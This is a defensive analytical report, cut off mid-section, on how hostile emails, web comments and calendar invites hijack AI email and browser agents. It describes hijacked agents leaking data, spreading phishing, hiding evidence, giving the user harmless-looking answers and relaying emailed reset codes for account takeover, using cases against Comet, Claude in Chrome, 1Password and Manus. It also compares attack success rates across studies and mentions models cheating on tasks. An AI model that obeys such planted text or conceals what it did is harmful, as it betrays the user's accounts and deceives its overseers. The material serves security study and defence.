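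A model that refuses to follow a rule may still leave it in place. In ten sequences of three sessions each, Opus 4.7 never followed the rule about the key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of every sequence. In another test, Opus recognized a planted rule about recommending a credit card, ignored it and suggested deleting it, but the rule remained in nine of ten cases. Gadgil and colleagues point out that the user might later switch to a weaker model while the rule is still there. These tests used coding agents, so the rates don't carry over to email, but an email agent that keeps notes in editable files could have the same weakness.

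### Spread to the victim's contacts

The addresses in a mailbox also give the attacker new targets. In another ZombieAgent demonstration, the hostile email led ChatGPT to collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then mailed the same hostile message to each address.

The attacker's server sent those messages, so a contact would see mail from a stranger instead of from the victim's account. Phishing sent by the victim's own agent, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues, is likely to be more convincing, but the agent needs permission to send mail. The ZombieAgent method requires only a way to leak the addresses.

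Radware (2026) said the flaw "could fuel" a worm-like campaign inside organizations. This is an inference, because Radware demonstrated collecting addresses and sending mail automatically but doesn't report that a second person's agent was hijacked and passed the message on.

Whether such mail would keep spreading depends on how many new hijacks each one causes:

R = n × s × p

Here n is the number of addresses taken from each mailbox, s is the share of those people who have a vulnerable agent that reads the message, and p is the chance that the message then hijacks the agent. With invented values of 50, 0.1 and 0.3, R is 1.5, and the attack grows. If a spam filter stops half the messages, R falls to 0.75 and the attack dies out. The attack would also slow inside a company, because colleagues' address books overlap. When many victims use the same hosted agent, one repair by the provider can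 bring p close to zero for all of them.

### Deleting the evidence

After the theft, an agent with permission to delete mail could delete the hostile message and any stolen data in the sent folder. Wu and colleagues tested theft and deletion only as separate goals, but it is reasonable to infer that one attack could combine them, since the same token can allow both.

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, Superhuman's leak and ZombieAgent relied instead on hostile text that was hard to see or that the agent's answer didn't mention. The email stayed in the mailbox, where an investigator could find it. The lasting version of ZombieAgent needed the email to stay, because the rule in ChatGPT's memory made ChatGPT return to that message each time. Deleting the email would cut off those instructions, but the rule would remain, and the attacker could presumably supply new instructions by sending another email with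 the same subject line.

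## When does a hijacked email agent give control of the victim's other accounts?

Most websites let users reset a forgotten password by email. The site sends a link or short code to the address on file and treats whoever uses it as the account's owner. Many sites also email a code to confirm an unfamiliar login, and some have no passwords and email a sign-in link each time. Someone who can read the bookkeeper's new mail may therefore be able to get into her accounting software and online shop accounts, even though she never connected her agent to them.

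In general terms, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker enters the victim's email address on another service's reset or sign-in page.
2. The service emails a code or a link to the victim.
3. The hijacked agent finds that message and discloses the code through an outbound channel.
4. The attacker enters the code and logs in.

Only the third step needs the agent. The attacker knows the victim's address because they have already emailed it, and anyone can enter an address on a password reset page. After the last step, the attacker has a login that works without the agent, so disconnecting the agent no longer shuts them out of that account.

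The agent has to leak very little. Even by the slow ZombieAgent method, a six-digit code would have taken only six web requests.

The attack fails if the service requires something besides the code, if the code expires before the attacker uses it, or if the agent doesn't read the message or doesn't disclose its contents.

### Brave's test on Comet

Brave demonstrated most of this sequence in 2025, in the test on Perplexity's Comet that Willison discussed. In the attack Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security*, a user opened a Reddit post, asked Comet to summarize it, and did nothing else. A comment on the post contained hidden instructions. Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then started signing in with that address, which prompted Perplexity to email a one-time code. The user was logged in to Gmail in the same browser, so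 Comet could read the code. It posted the address and the code in a reply to the Reddit comment, so the attacker could take over the Perplexity account.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity introduced a first fix two days later, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its account a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. According to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data. The two positions may be compatible, since a patch can stop the demonstrated attack but miss a variant. Brave is also developing a browsing agent, so it competes with Perplexity.

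Comet is a browser agent, and it relied on an open Gmail session. An agent with only mail tools couldn't have opened the account page or started the sign-in, but the attacker can do both from their own computer. The agent then only has to find a message and send out a few characters, which an ordinary email agent's permissions easily allow. Much of the danger therefore applies to ordinary email agents too. With a browser agent, there is also a risk that the attacker can reach every other site where the user is logged in.

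### One email and three accounts

In a later demonstration, the hostile text arrived by email and the stolen codes gave access to accounts at well-known services. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes this attack on Anthropic's browser extension, which lets Claude read and operate web pages. The victim asked Claude to summarize recent mail. After Claude read the attackers' message, their program ran in the victim's browser with access to the open Gmail session.

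Zenity, a security company, used this access to enter accounts on three services:

- On Slack, the attackers' server began a sign-in with the victim's address. Slack emailed a confirmation code, the program passed it on, and the server completed the sign-in.
- On X, the attackers requested a password reset and used the emailed code to finish it.
- On Claude.ai, which emails its users a sign-in link, the program used the link to log in.

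The Claude.ai account also gave the attackers access to the victim's earlier chats and uploaded files, and to any services the victim had connected to Claude, such as Google Drive and Calendar.

Zenity's attack depended less on the model's judgment than Brave's test, where Comet had to follow the attacker's instructions at every step, from the account page to the Reddit reply. Zenity's attack had to deceive the model only once. An ordinary program then watched the mailbox and relayed the codes without further decisions by the model.

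Zenity reported the problem to Anthropic in December 2025 and the account takeovers in January 2026. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and said the second was ineligible for its disclosure program. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the researchers showed the attack at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the findings as unpatched at publication. The demonstration shows that the whole sequence can work against real services, but Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, gives no success rate.

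### Accounts that are already open

An attacker doesn't need a code for an account that the agent can already use. In Zenity's work on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, also covered by SecurityWeek, one planted comment on X led the agent to open WhatsApp in the victim's browser and send phishing messages to every contact. The attacker can use such an account for as long as the hijack lasts, without a login of their own.

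The difference matters less when the open account is a password manager. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* targeted 1Password, which stores a user's logins in an encrypted vault. To sign in on a new device, a user needs both the account password and a Secret Key, a long code generated on the user's own device. This strongly protects against a stolen password, but in the setup Zenity tested, the 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to the vault's website.

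The attacker sent a calendar invitation containing hostile text, and the user asked Comet to handle the meeting. Comet opened the user's 1Password vault, looked up a login, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker in a web address. In a second version, Comet changed the 1Password account's password to one the attacker had chosen, then sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key. The attacker then had everything needed to sign in from another device. In both versions, Comet gave the user a harmless-looking answer.

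1Password considers this a risk of AI browsers in general. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, write that the attack doesn't break the product's encryption or login system, since the agent can do only what a signed-in user could. They also write that the extension gives access to one item at a time and has no command for exporting a whole vault. That limits the theft of single passwords, but it gives little protection in the second version, where the attacker can sign in directly and no longer needs the extension.

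According to Zenity, a second login factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from signing in after the password change. A company's central login system would have blocked the change unless an administrator approved it. Neither would have stopped Comet from reading logins in the unlocked vault.

Both companies made changes after Zenity's report of November 2025. 1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to the vault's website, and users can require a confirmation before the extension fills in a login. Perplexity improved its detection of hostile text, made Comet ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, and let users block the agent from chosen sites. Zenity considers this block the strongest of Perplexity's measures because it works regardless of what the agent has read. It would have prevented the whole attack, but only for users who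 had listed 1Password as a blocked site. When Zenity published its findings, automatic sign-in and the long unlock period were still the defaults.

### Code that runs on the agent's server

Some agents can write and run programs, which may give an attacker access to the agent's credentials. In October 2026, TechRadar reported that researchers at Salt Labs had found that a single email could get past the guardrails of Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's mail and other services. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*, hidden text in the email led Manus to run the researchers' code on its server before its protections could fully intervene. Meta has since patched the flaw through its bug bounty program.

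An email agent needs access tokens for the services its user has connected. If the attacker's code can read those tokens, the attacker doesn't have to request a password reset or wait for a verification code. A copied token usually works from another computer until it expires or someone revokes it, and it may give access to a calendar or file store as well as the mailbox. Warning the user after the attacker's code has run is too late to keep the tokens secret, but it can still prompt the user to revoke them.

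Keeping the token out of the model's sight therefore protects it only if programs that the model runs can't read it either.

### Tests with security codes

*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment for hijacked agents, separately tests the agent's part in an account takeover, which is disclosing a security code. In its simulated workspace, one of the attacker's six goals is to have the agent send the user's Facebook security code to an outside address. Each goal is paired with each of 40 ordinary user tasks, so the code theft accounts for 40 of AgentDojo's 629 test cases. The code is already in the mailbox and nobody tries to log in with it, so these cases don't test whether the agent would send a code in time for an attacker to use it.

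The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks with five different goals, one of which was sending a two-factor code to a stranger, succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. These averages are weak evidence about codes in particular, because they cover goals as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program, and CAISI stresses that success varied widely between goals.

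In a 2025 CAISI evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4), according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The choice of model clearly makes a large difference, but 4% is still too high for an agent with access to the login codes for a bank account, especially if the attacker can try again.

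All of these models are now old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers newer ones, with hostile text placed in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. But CAISI doesn't name the test's four attacker goals, so the result can't be compared with the earlier figures for codes.

### Which protections break the sequence?

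The most effective protections require more than access to the mailbox to enter an account. A *passkey* does this by replacing the password with a credential stored on the user's device or in a password manager, so nothing useful to the attacker arrives by email. 1Password explains that a passkey is tied to the website it was created on and produces a one-time signature at each login, so there is no reusable secret to steal.

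If a service offers to restore access by email when a user loses a passkey, the attacker can choose that option and bypass the passkey. A passkey also doesn't restrict a browser agent once the user has logged in.

An authenticator app can also stop an attacker who has reset the password by email. The app calculates a short login code on the user's phone, usually from the time and a secret it shares with the service, and this code doesn't pass through the email agent. But some services let a user who has lost the phone turn off the app by email, and some users keep their backup codes in the mailbox. Others keep the authenticator's codes in their password manager, so an attacker who takes over the vault gets both the codes and the passwords.

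A service can also bind an emailed code to a device, but the protection depends on which device. A code that works only in the browser that requested it would have stopped Brave's attack, because Comet requested the code in the victim's browser and the attacker needed to use it in a different one. This restriction doesn't stop an attacker who requests the reset from their own browser, since the code then works there. To stop both attacks, the service has to require a device that the owner registered earlier, and it needs a safe way to replace that device if the owner loses it.

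Short expiry helps when the agent checks mail infrequently. Suppose a code is valid for *L* minutes, the agent reads new mail every *T* minutes, and the attacker requests the code at a random moment. The chance that the agent reads the code before it expires is *L*/*T*, or 1 if *L* is larger than *T*. Here are some invented examples:

| The agent reads new mail | Code valid for 10 minutes | Code valid for 2 minutes |
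|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 100% | 40% |
| Every hour | 17% | 3% |
| Once a day | 0.7% | 0.1% |

An attacker can improve the odds that the agent reads a code before it expires by requesting more codes or by guessing when the victim starts work. Expiry gives almost no protection against a program that watches the mailbox continuously, as in Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome. Very short time limits also lock out legitimate users whose mail arrives late.

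The most direct defense is to hide authentication mail from the agent. Software between the agent and the mail service can leave these messages out of every search, while the victim can still read them in her ordinary mail program. Gmail's permission scopes can't exclude them, so the software has to recognize them itself. If it recognizes the messages from 95 out of 100 services, the attacker can still try the victim's accounts at the other five. A browser agent that opens the mailbox as a web page would bypass the software.

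Hiding these messages can also stop the agent from doing what the user wants. In the *RAISED* example, the user wanted the agent to fetch a verification code and finish changing a password. A password manager can do some of this work without showing the agent any secrets. In 1Password's integration with Claude, the user approves a request in the desktop app, and 1Password fills the password and one-time code directly into the page. This works for codes that 1Password generates for a saved login, but not for codes that arrive by email. 1Password notes that the integration doesn't yet support passkeys. The integration also doesn't control what the agent does after signing in.

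An owner who can do only one thing should check the recovery options for her most important accounts. If an account can be recovered by email alone, its passkey or authenticator app won't keep out someone who controls her agent.

### Recovering after a hijack

If the bookkeeper discovers that a stranger has logged in to her accounting software, it is safer to disconnect the hijacked agent first, then clean up the mailbox, and only then secure the accounting software and her other accounts. If she resets the accounting password while the agent can still read her mail, the attacker may be able to request another reset and get back in.

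Changing the mailbox password is worth doing in case the attacker has learned it, but several kinds of access can survive the change:

| What may remain | Why a new mailbox password may not remove it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access token | The token works without the password, and the provider may not cancel it when the password changes | Remove the agent from the mail provider's list of connected applications |
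| Forwarding rules and filters | The mail service runs them itself | Delete any that she didn't create |
| Instructions in the agent's memory | The agent stores them outside the mailbox | Delete them before reconnecting the agent |
| Connected services | Each service has issued its own token | Revoke the agent's access at each service |
| Scheduled tasks and unfamiliar agents | They run under her account with the AI company | Delete them there |
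| Shared files | The attacker opens them from their own account | Remove unknown people from the sharing settings |
| Logins to other accounts | Those services have their own passwords and sessions | Sign out all devices, change the passwords and check the recovery addresses |

Deleting the agent's app, or even closing the victim's account with the AI company, may leave the agent's token valid at the mail service that issued it. If an attacker has copied the token, for example by running code on the agent's server, the copy would also still work. Revoking the agent's access at the mail service should stop both the agent and the attacker.

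In an attack on Claude in Chrome that Zenity demonstrated, the attackers used a program to give their own account editing rights to every file in the victim's Google Drive. Zenity points out that this access remains even if the victim changes their password, ends all open sessions and resets two-factor authentication. None of those measures affects the attackers' account, which Google Drive now treats as an invited collaborator.

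An attacker can gain equally persistent access by tricking the victim into creating a new agent. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes another Zenity finding, in which an employee who clicked a manipulated link unknowingly created an agent in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. Every five minutes, the agent checked the employee's Outlook mail for the attacker's orders, carried them out through services the employee had already connected, and sent back the results. It never asked for approval. This attack created a new agent rather than hijacking an existing email agent, but a victim of either attack should check for unfamiliar agents and schedules.

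An attacker who got into the victim's password manager may have copied what was in it. Even after she regains control of the vault, she has to replace the stored passwords, starting with the one for her email, and any recovery codes she kept with them.

Before deleting anything, she should also save a copy of the hostile message and the agent's log outside the mailbox, since they may be the only record of what the attacker took. She should then delete the original message, including from the trash, so that no later search finds it.

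## How often do these attacks succeed?

Published success rates for attacks on AI agents range from a fraction of a percent to 100%. An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal in a test, so it depends on which goal the testers choose and what they count as an attempt. It also varies widely with the wording of the attack message, even for a single model.

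### Forged mailbox states in controlled trials

Wu and colleagues measured the highest success rates for email. Their forged mailbox states succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%) across four goals, six models and four agent frameworks. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the messages.

The researchers tested nine other methods in the same trials. Four fixed templates, which differ slightly in how they order the agent to do something, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. Messages that a language model wrote freely, knowing only the goal, succeeded 14.38% of the time. The most successful of the nine was TAP, at 33.13%, in which a language model keeps rewriting a hostile message in response to an evaluator's feedback.

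Each cell in this table combines 80 trials:

| Target model | Plainest template | TAP | Forged mailbox state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25% | 12.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.25% | 28.75% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.75% | 35% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.25% | 38.75% | 78.75% |
| GLM-4.6 | 5% | 42.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10% | 41.25% | 85% |

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plainest template worked in 1 of 80 trials, and the forged mailbox state worked in 46 of 80. The choice of message affected the success rate more than the choice of model. Switching from the plainest template to the forged state raised the rate by at least 56 percentage points for every model, while the gap between the most and least resistant models under the forged state was 27.5 points.

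The comparison with TAP somewhat favors the new attack. TAP learns from feedback, but the researchers tuned its messages on a separate setup and then froze them. Freezing them is realistic for a stranger who can't watch the victim's agent. But the researchers also gave the generator of the forged-state messages reference material on how mail systems word their notices, which may explain part of the new attack's lead.

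Wu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 77% for the overall success rate. This interval treats the 480 trials as independent, but they used only 120 different messages, each tested on four frameworks. If every message worked on either all four frameworks or none, the trials would be only as informative as 120 independent ones. The interval would then be about 65% to 81%, and even its lower end is almost twice TAP's rate.

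### Sixty-three applications

Wu and colleagues also attacked applications that other people had built. They started with 104 candidates and kept the 63 that connected a language model to working email tools and completed the test workflow with a trial mailbox.

The researchers ran each application on each of the six models with a Gmail account, for a total of 378 combinations. Each time, they tried to steal a planted email. They eventually succeeded on every combination, and the first success took 1.84 attempts on average.

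Because each instance contributes exactly one success, the number of attempts also gives a success rate per attempt:

| Model | Attempts needed for 63 hijacks | Average | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 | 99 | 1.57 | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 103 | 1.63 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 121 | 1.92 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 2.11 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 151 | 2.40 | 42% |
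| All | 696 | 1.84 | 54% |

In the controlled trials, data theft succeeded 76.7% of the time, a higher rate than with a single message against the applications. The applications' own standing instructions may have helped them resist the attack, or the applications may have malfunctioned more often.

The researchers report that the attack succeeded against all 63 applications, but they repeated it until it worked. At 54% per attempt, five attempts would be enough for about 98% of instances, and even an attack that worked one time in fifty would eventually have reached 100%. The result does show that none of these applications had a safeguard that reliably stopped the theft.

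The 63 are a sample of working agents with the relevant powers, so the result can't be read as a rate for all email agents. Leaving out broken software makes sense, since nobody can hijack an agent that doesn't run. But if the test workflow included sending mail, applications that could only read mail would have been excluded too. Those would have been among the safer ones, because data theft requires an agent that can send mail.

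In a second experiment, the researchers kept GPT-5.2 as the model and varied the mail service. They tested up to 63 applications on each of ten services, for 492 instances, and again hijacked all of them. The average number of attempts ranged from 1.73 to 2.04 across services. Such small variation is to be expected, because the attack works through text the model reads, whichever company delivers it.

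Wu and colleagues report a total of 870 instances across the two experiments, but Gmail with GPT-5.2 appears in both, with the same 63 instances and 121 attempts. They seem to have counted these instances twice, which would leave 807 distinct ones. The correction barely changes the results. The average over the 807 instances is 1.87 attempts.

### Reports to 67 vendors

The researchers reported the problem to the makers of the 63 applications and the four frameworks. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports also led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalog of known security flaws.

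These responses are evidence that the flaws exist outside the laboratory, but they don't confirm the success rates, because a vendor can acknowledge a flaw without repeating the experiment. Wu and colleagues withheld the CVE identifiers and the vendors' names because the flaws still hadn't been fixed when they published. That protects users from copycat attacks, but it also prevents the bookkeeper from looking up whether her own agent is affected.

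### Email attacks on a live agent

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) found much lower rates for email. They ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts for Gmail and three chat services, plus a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They attacked it through several channels with five goals: sending out wallet secrets from the agent's files, turning off the firewall, running a downloaded program, forwarding a summary of the inbox and transferring cryptocurrency. When an attack seemed to succeed, they checked for real effects such as sent mail or changed settings.

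The email tests combined ten ways of presenting the attack with the five goals, which gave 50 cases for each model. The attacks succeeded in 20% of cases against GPT-5.3-Codex, 12% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6% each against Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and 2%, or one case, against Claude Opus 4.6.

Each of these percentages comes from a single run of 50 cases, so they are rough. One success in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%, and ten successes with a rate from about 11% to 33%. The data support the conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, but they are not enough to rank the three models in between.

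Other channels gave very different results on the same agent:

| Where the hostile text was | Cases per model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web posts | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Files on the agent's computer | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Links to code | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |

Attacks through group chat succeeded every time, on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this to how OpenClaw assembles the model's input. It labels a group member's message "user", the same label it gives requests from the agent's owner, whereas it labels the text of an email as a tool result. The attack even worked from an account that had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately. Using a more cautious model didn't lower the success rate, which suggests that OpenClaw itself causes much of the problem and that a security score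 for the model alone can't measure the risk.

### The public competition

Dziemian and colleagues gathered far more attempts through a three-week competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for $40,000 in prizes. After removing duplicates, the organizers had 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

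Of the three kinds of agent in the scenarios, those that call tools, as most email agents do, were the easiest to hijack, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding. The success rate was 3.13% for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% for coding agents.

The contestants had an easier job than the stranger in the bookkeeper example in that they could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. But nearly all scenarios also required the agent's final answer to conceal what had happened, which made the attack harder. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, would count a theft as a success even if the agent told the victim about it afterward.

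### Why the rates are so far apart

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time in the competition and 65% of the time in the controlled trials of forged mailbox states. The model was the same in both, so most of this gap must have other causes.

The concealment rule explains some of the gap. The agent carried out the harmful action in about 16% of the competition attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about half of those attempts also passed the check on the final answer. Without that check, the two rates compared would be 16% and 65%.

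Differences in the quality of the messages probably account for much of the remainder. The competition's count of attempts includes rough drafts and messages by beginners. Contestants could test a message as often as they liked, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. The forged-state messages, by contrast, all followed a recipe the researchers had already worked out.

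Dziemian and colleagues' data show how much this selection matters. They took 2,679 messages that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all the models. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of them succeeded, compared with 8.5% before. The collection favors the attacker because it includes messages that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Claude Opus 4.5, still only 2.5% succeeded. The 44 messages that had beaten Opus 4.5 were especially strong, succeeding against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

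Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because real attackers know less about the conversation. This holds for the messages they collected, but it can't hold for every message, because attackers who knew nothing about the conversation succeeded 65% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The attacks' goals help explain the low success rates for email in *LivePI*. Turning off a firewall or transferring cryptocurrency has nothing to do with reading mail, so an emailed instruction to do either is suspicious. By contrast, an attack that forges the mailbox state tries to trigger an operation that mail agents perform all the time. The ten ways of presenting the attack in *LivePI* also came from earlier research and did not adapt to the target. A few resemble the forged state, such as a fake notice describing the harmful action as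 routine maintenance, but in Zhao and colleagues' descriptions, none claims that the mailbox itself is broken.

The tests also used different models, but model age doesn't fully explain the difference in success rates. *LivePI* used GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used in the forged-state trials. But Claude Opus 4.5 is older than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and attacks on it succeeded far less often. Those two models were tested separately, so only a trial of the same messages on both could show which resists better.

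Finally, some headline figures count attempts and others count targets. The same experiment can yield a low rate of one kind and a high rate of the other:

| Test | Successes per attempt | Targets that fell at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Forged state, applications on Gmail | 54% | 378 of 378 instances |
| Competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 scenarios |
| Competition, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 scenarios |

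A company that advertises a 0.5% success rate and a critic who says that attackers broke the model in a third of scenarios could both be describing Claude Opus 4.5. (The organizers left the four scenarios of a small opening round out of these results.)

The bookkeeper should care more about the rate per target. She has one mailbox, and the stranger can write to it more than once.

### What repetition does to a low rate

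If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* = 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attacker would need 35 attempts for a better than even chance.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
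|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overstates the danger to a single target. Several published tests report success rates for both one attempt and many, so the formula's predictions can be compared with measured results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

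| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower in every row, and the gap is widest after many attempts. (The last two rows are less certain, because rounding a rate as small as 0.2% noticeably changes the prediction.)

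The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to hijack than others. Suppose that half of all agents are hijacked by 4% of messages and the other half by none. The average is still 2% per attempt, but after 50 attempts the attacker has hijacked 87% of the vulnerable half. That is about 44% of all agents, compared with 64% if all were equally vulnerable. In general, a mixture of easy and hard targets resists repeated attempts more often than a uniform group with the same average, because the chance of resisting *k* attempts, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, is a convex function of the success rate per attempt, *p*.

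The competition shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts that at least one attack would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but this happened in only 35%. Contestants did not spread their attempts evenly, which accounts for some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

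The chance of success can also change during a real attack. If one address sends fifty strange messages, the mail service may block the sender or the bookkeeper may notice. But an attacker who learns from failures will do better over time. In the competition, attacks on several models began to succeed more often after several thousand attempts, possibly because contestants had found a strategy that worked and reused it. The stranger targeting the bookkeeper learns much less from each failure, because they see only that no invoice arrived.

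Success also depends partly on chance, so the same message can fail on one run and succeed on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful messages on the same models, many failed.

A low success rate doesn't protect people much against an attacker who writes to thousands of them. If 10,000 agents read a hostile message and 0.2% of them comply on average, the expected number of hijacks is 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Dependence affects only how the hijacks cluster. If all the agents use the same model and similar software, one message might hijack hundreds of them and another might hijack none.

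### Newer models

Companies have since replaced the models in the forged-state trials, *LivePI* and the competition, and the successors do much better on general tests of prompt injection. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, now publishes a tracker of current models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks compromises each model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest chances, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Claude models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%, and open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

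The same tracker also measures how often models cheat on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, but a model that rarely cheats could still be easy for an outsider to hijack.

The most detailed figures are for models from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier on Security, also come from a Gray Swan test with up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Hijacked within 15 attempts |
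|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

OpenAI's own tests show lower attack success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they count single attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text is in emails, web pages, files or other material that an agent processes. The rate for direct prompt injection was about 0.05%, but an email agent mostly faces indirect attacks. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not estimates of how often real accounts are taken over.

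Success rates depend on the model's working environment for newer models too. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, one attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. For Opus 5 working as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers don't choose at random, so their success rate could be higher.

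These low rates may not hold for the bookkeeper's mailbox. Wu and colleagues tested none of these newer models, but their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why a good score on one set of messages may not carry over to another. The four templates had success rates between 1.25% and 2.5% against Sonnet 4.6, but most of the forged-state messages succeeded. Opus 5 and Gemini 4 may well resist those messages too, since their developers have had time to train against attacks of this kind. Running the 120 messages on them would test this with little effort.

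### Attempts and losses outside the laboratory

All these rates come from tests in which researchers and contestants attacked systems set up for the purpose. The phishing emails that Barracuda found show that criminals have at least begun to try these attacks.

Hostile emails are evidence only of attempts. An agent is hijacked only if it reads the message and follows the instructions in it, and even then the victim may not lose money, data or control of an account. In the hidden instructions that Barracuda found, the attacker only asks an assistant to vouch for the message, so the victim would also have to believe the assistant. The number of hostile emails may therefore be far higher than the number of people harmed.

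The count of confirmed losses could equally be too low. Nobody has publicly identified a victim of leaks such as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, but a hijack is easy to miss. If the bookkeeper later found that a stranger had her invoice, she might well blame a stolen password.

Calculating a success rate for real attacks requires knowing how many hostile messages agents have read and what the agents did next. Mail providers can see the messages, and AI companies can see the tool calls on their own servers. Matching these records would show how many attempts led to an unauthorized operation, though victims would still have to report the resulting harm.

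## Can the model or a filter recognise the hostile message?

Many defences rely on a model to recognise that the stranger's message is hostile. The developer of the bookkeeper's agent can warn it about such messages, mark her mail as untrusted, or choose a model trained to ignore injected instructions. A filter can examine the mail before the agent reads it, and a second model can check the agent's planned action before the software carries it out. All of these depend on a model's judgment, so an attacker may find wording that defeats them.

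### Warnings and markers

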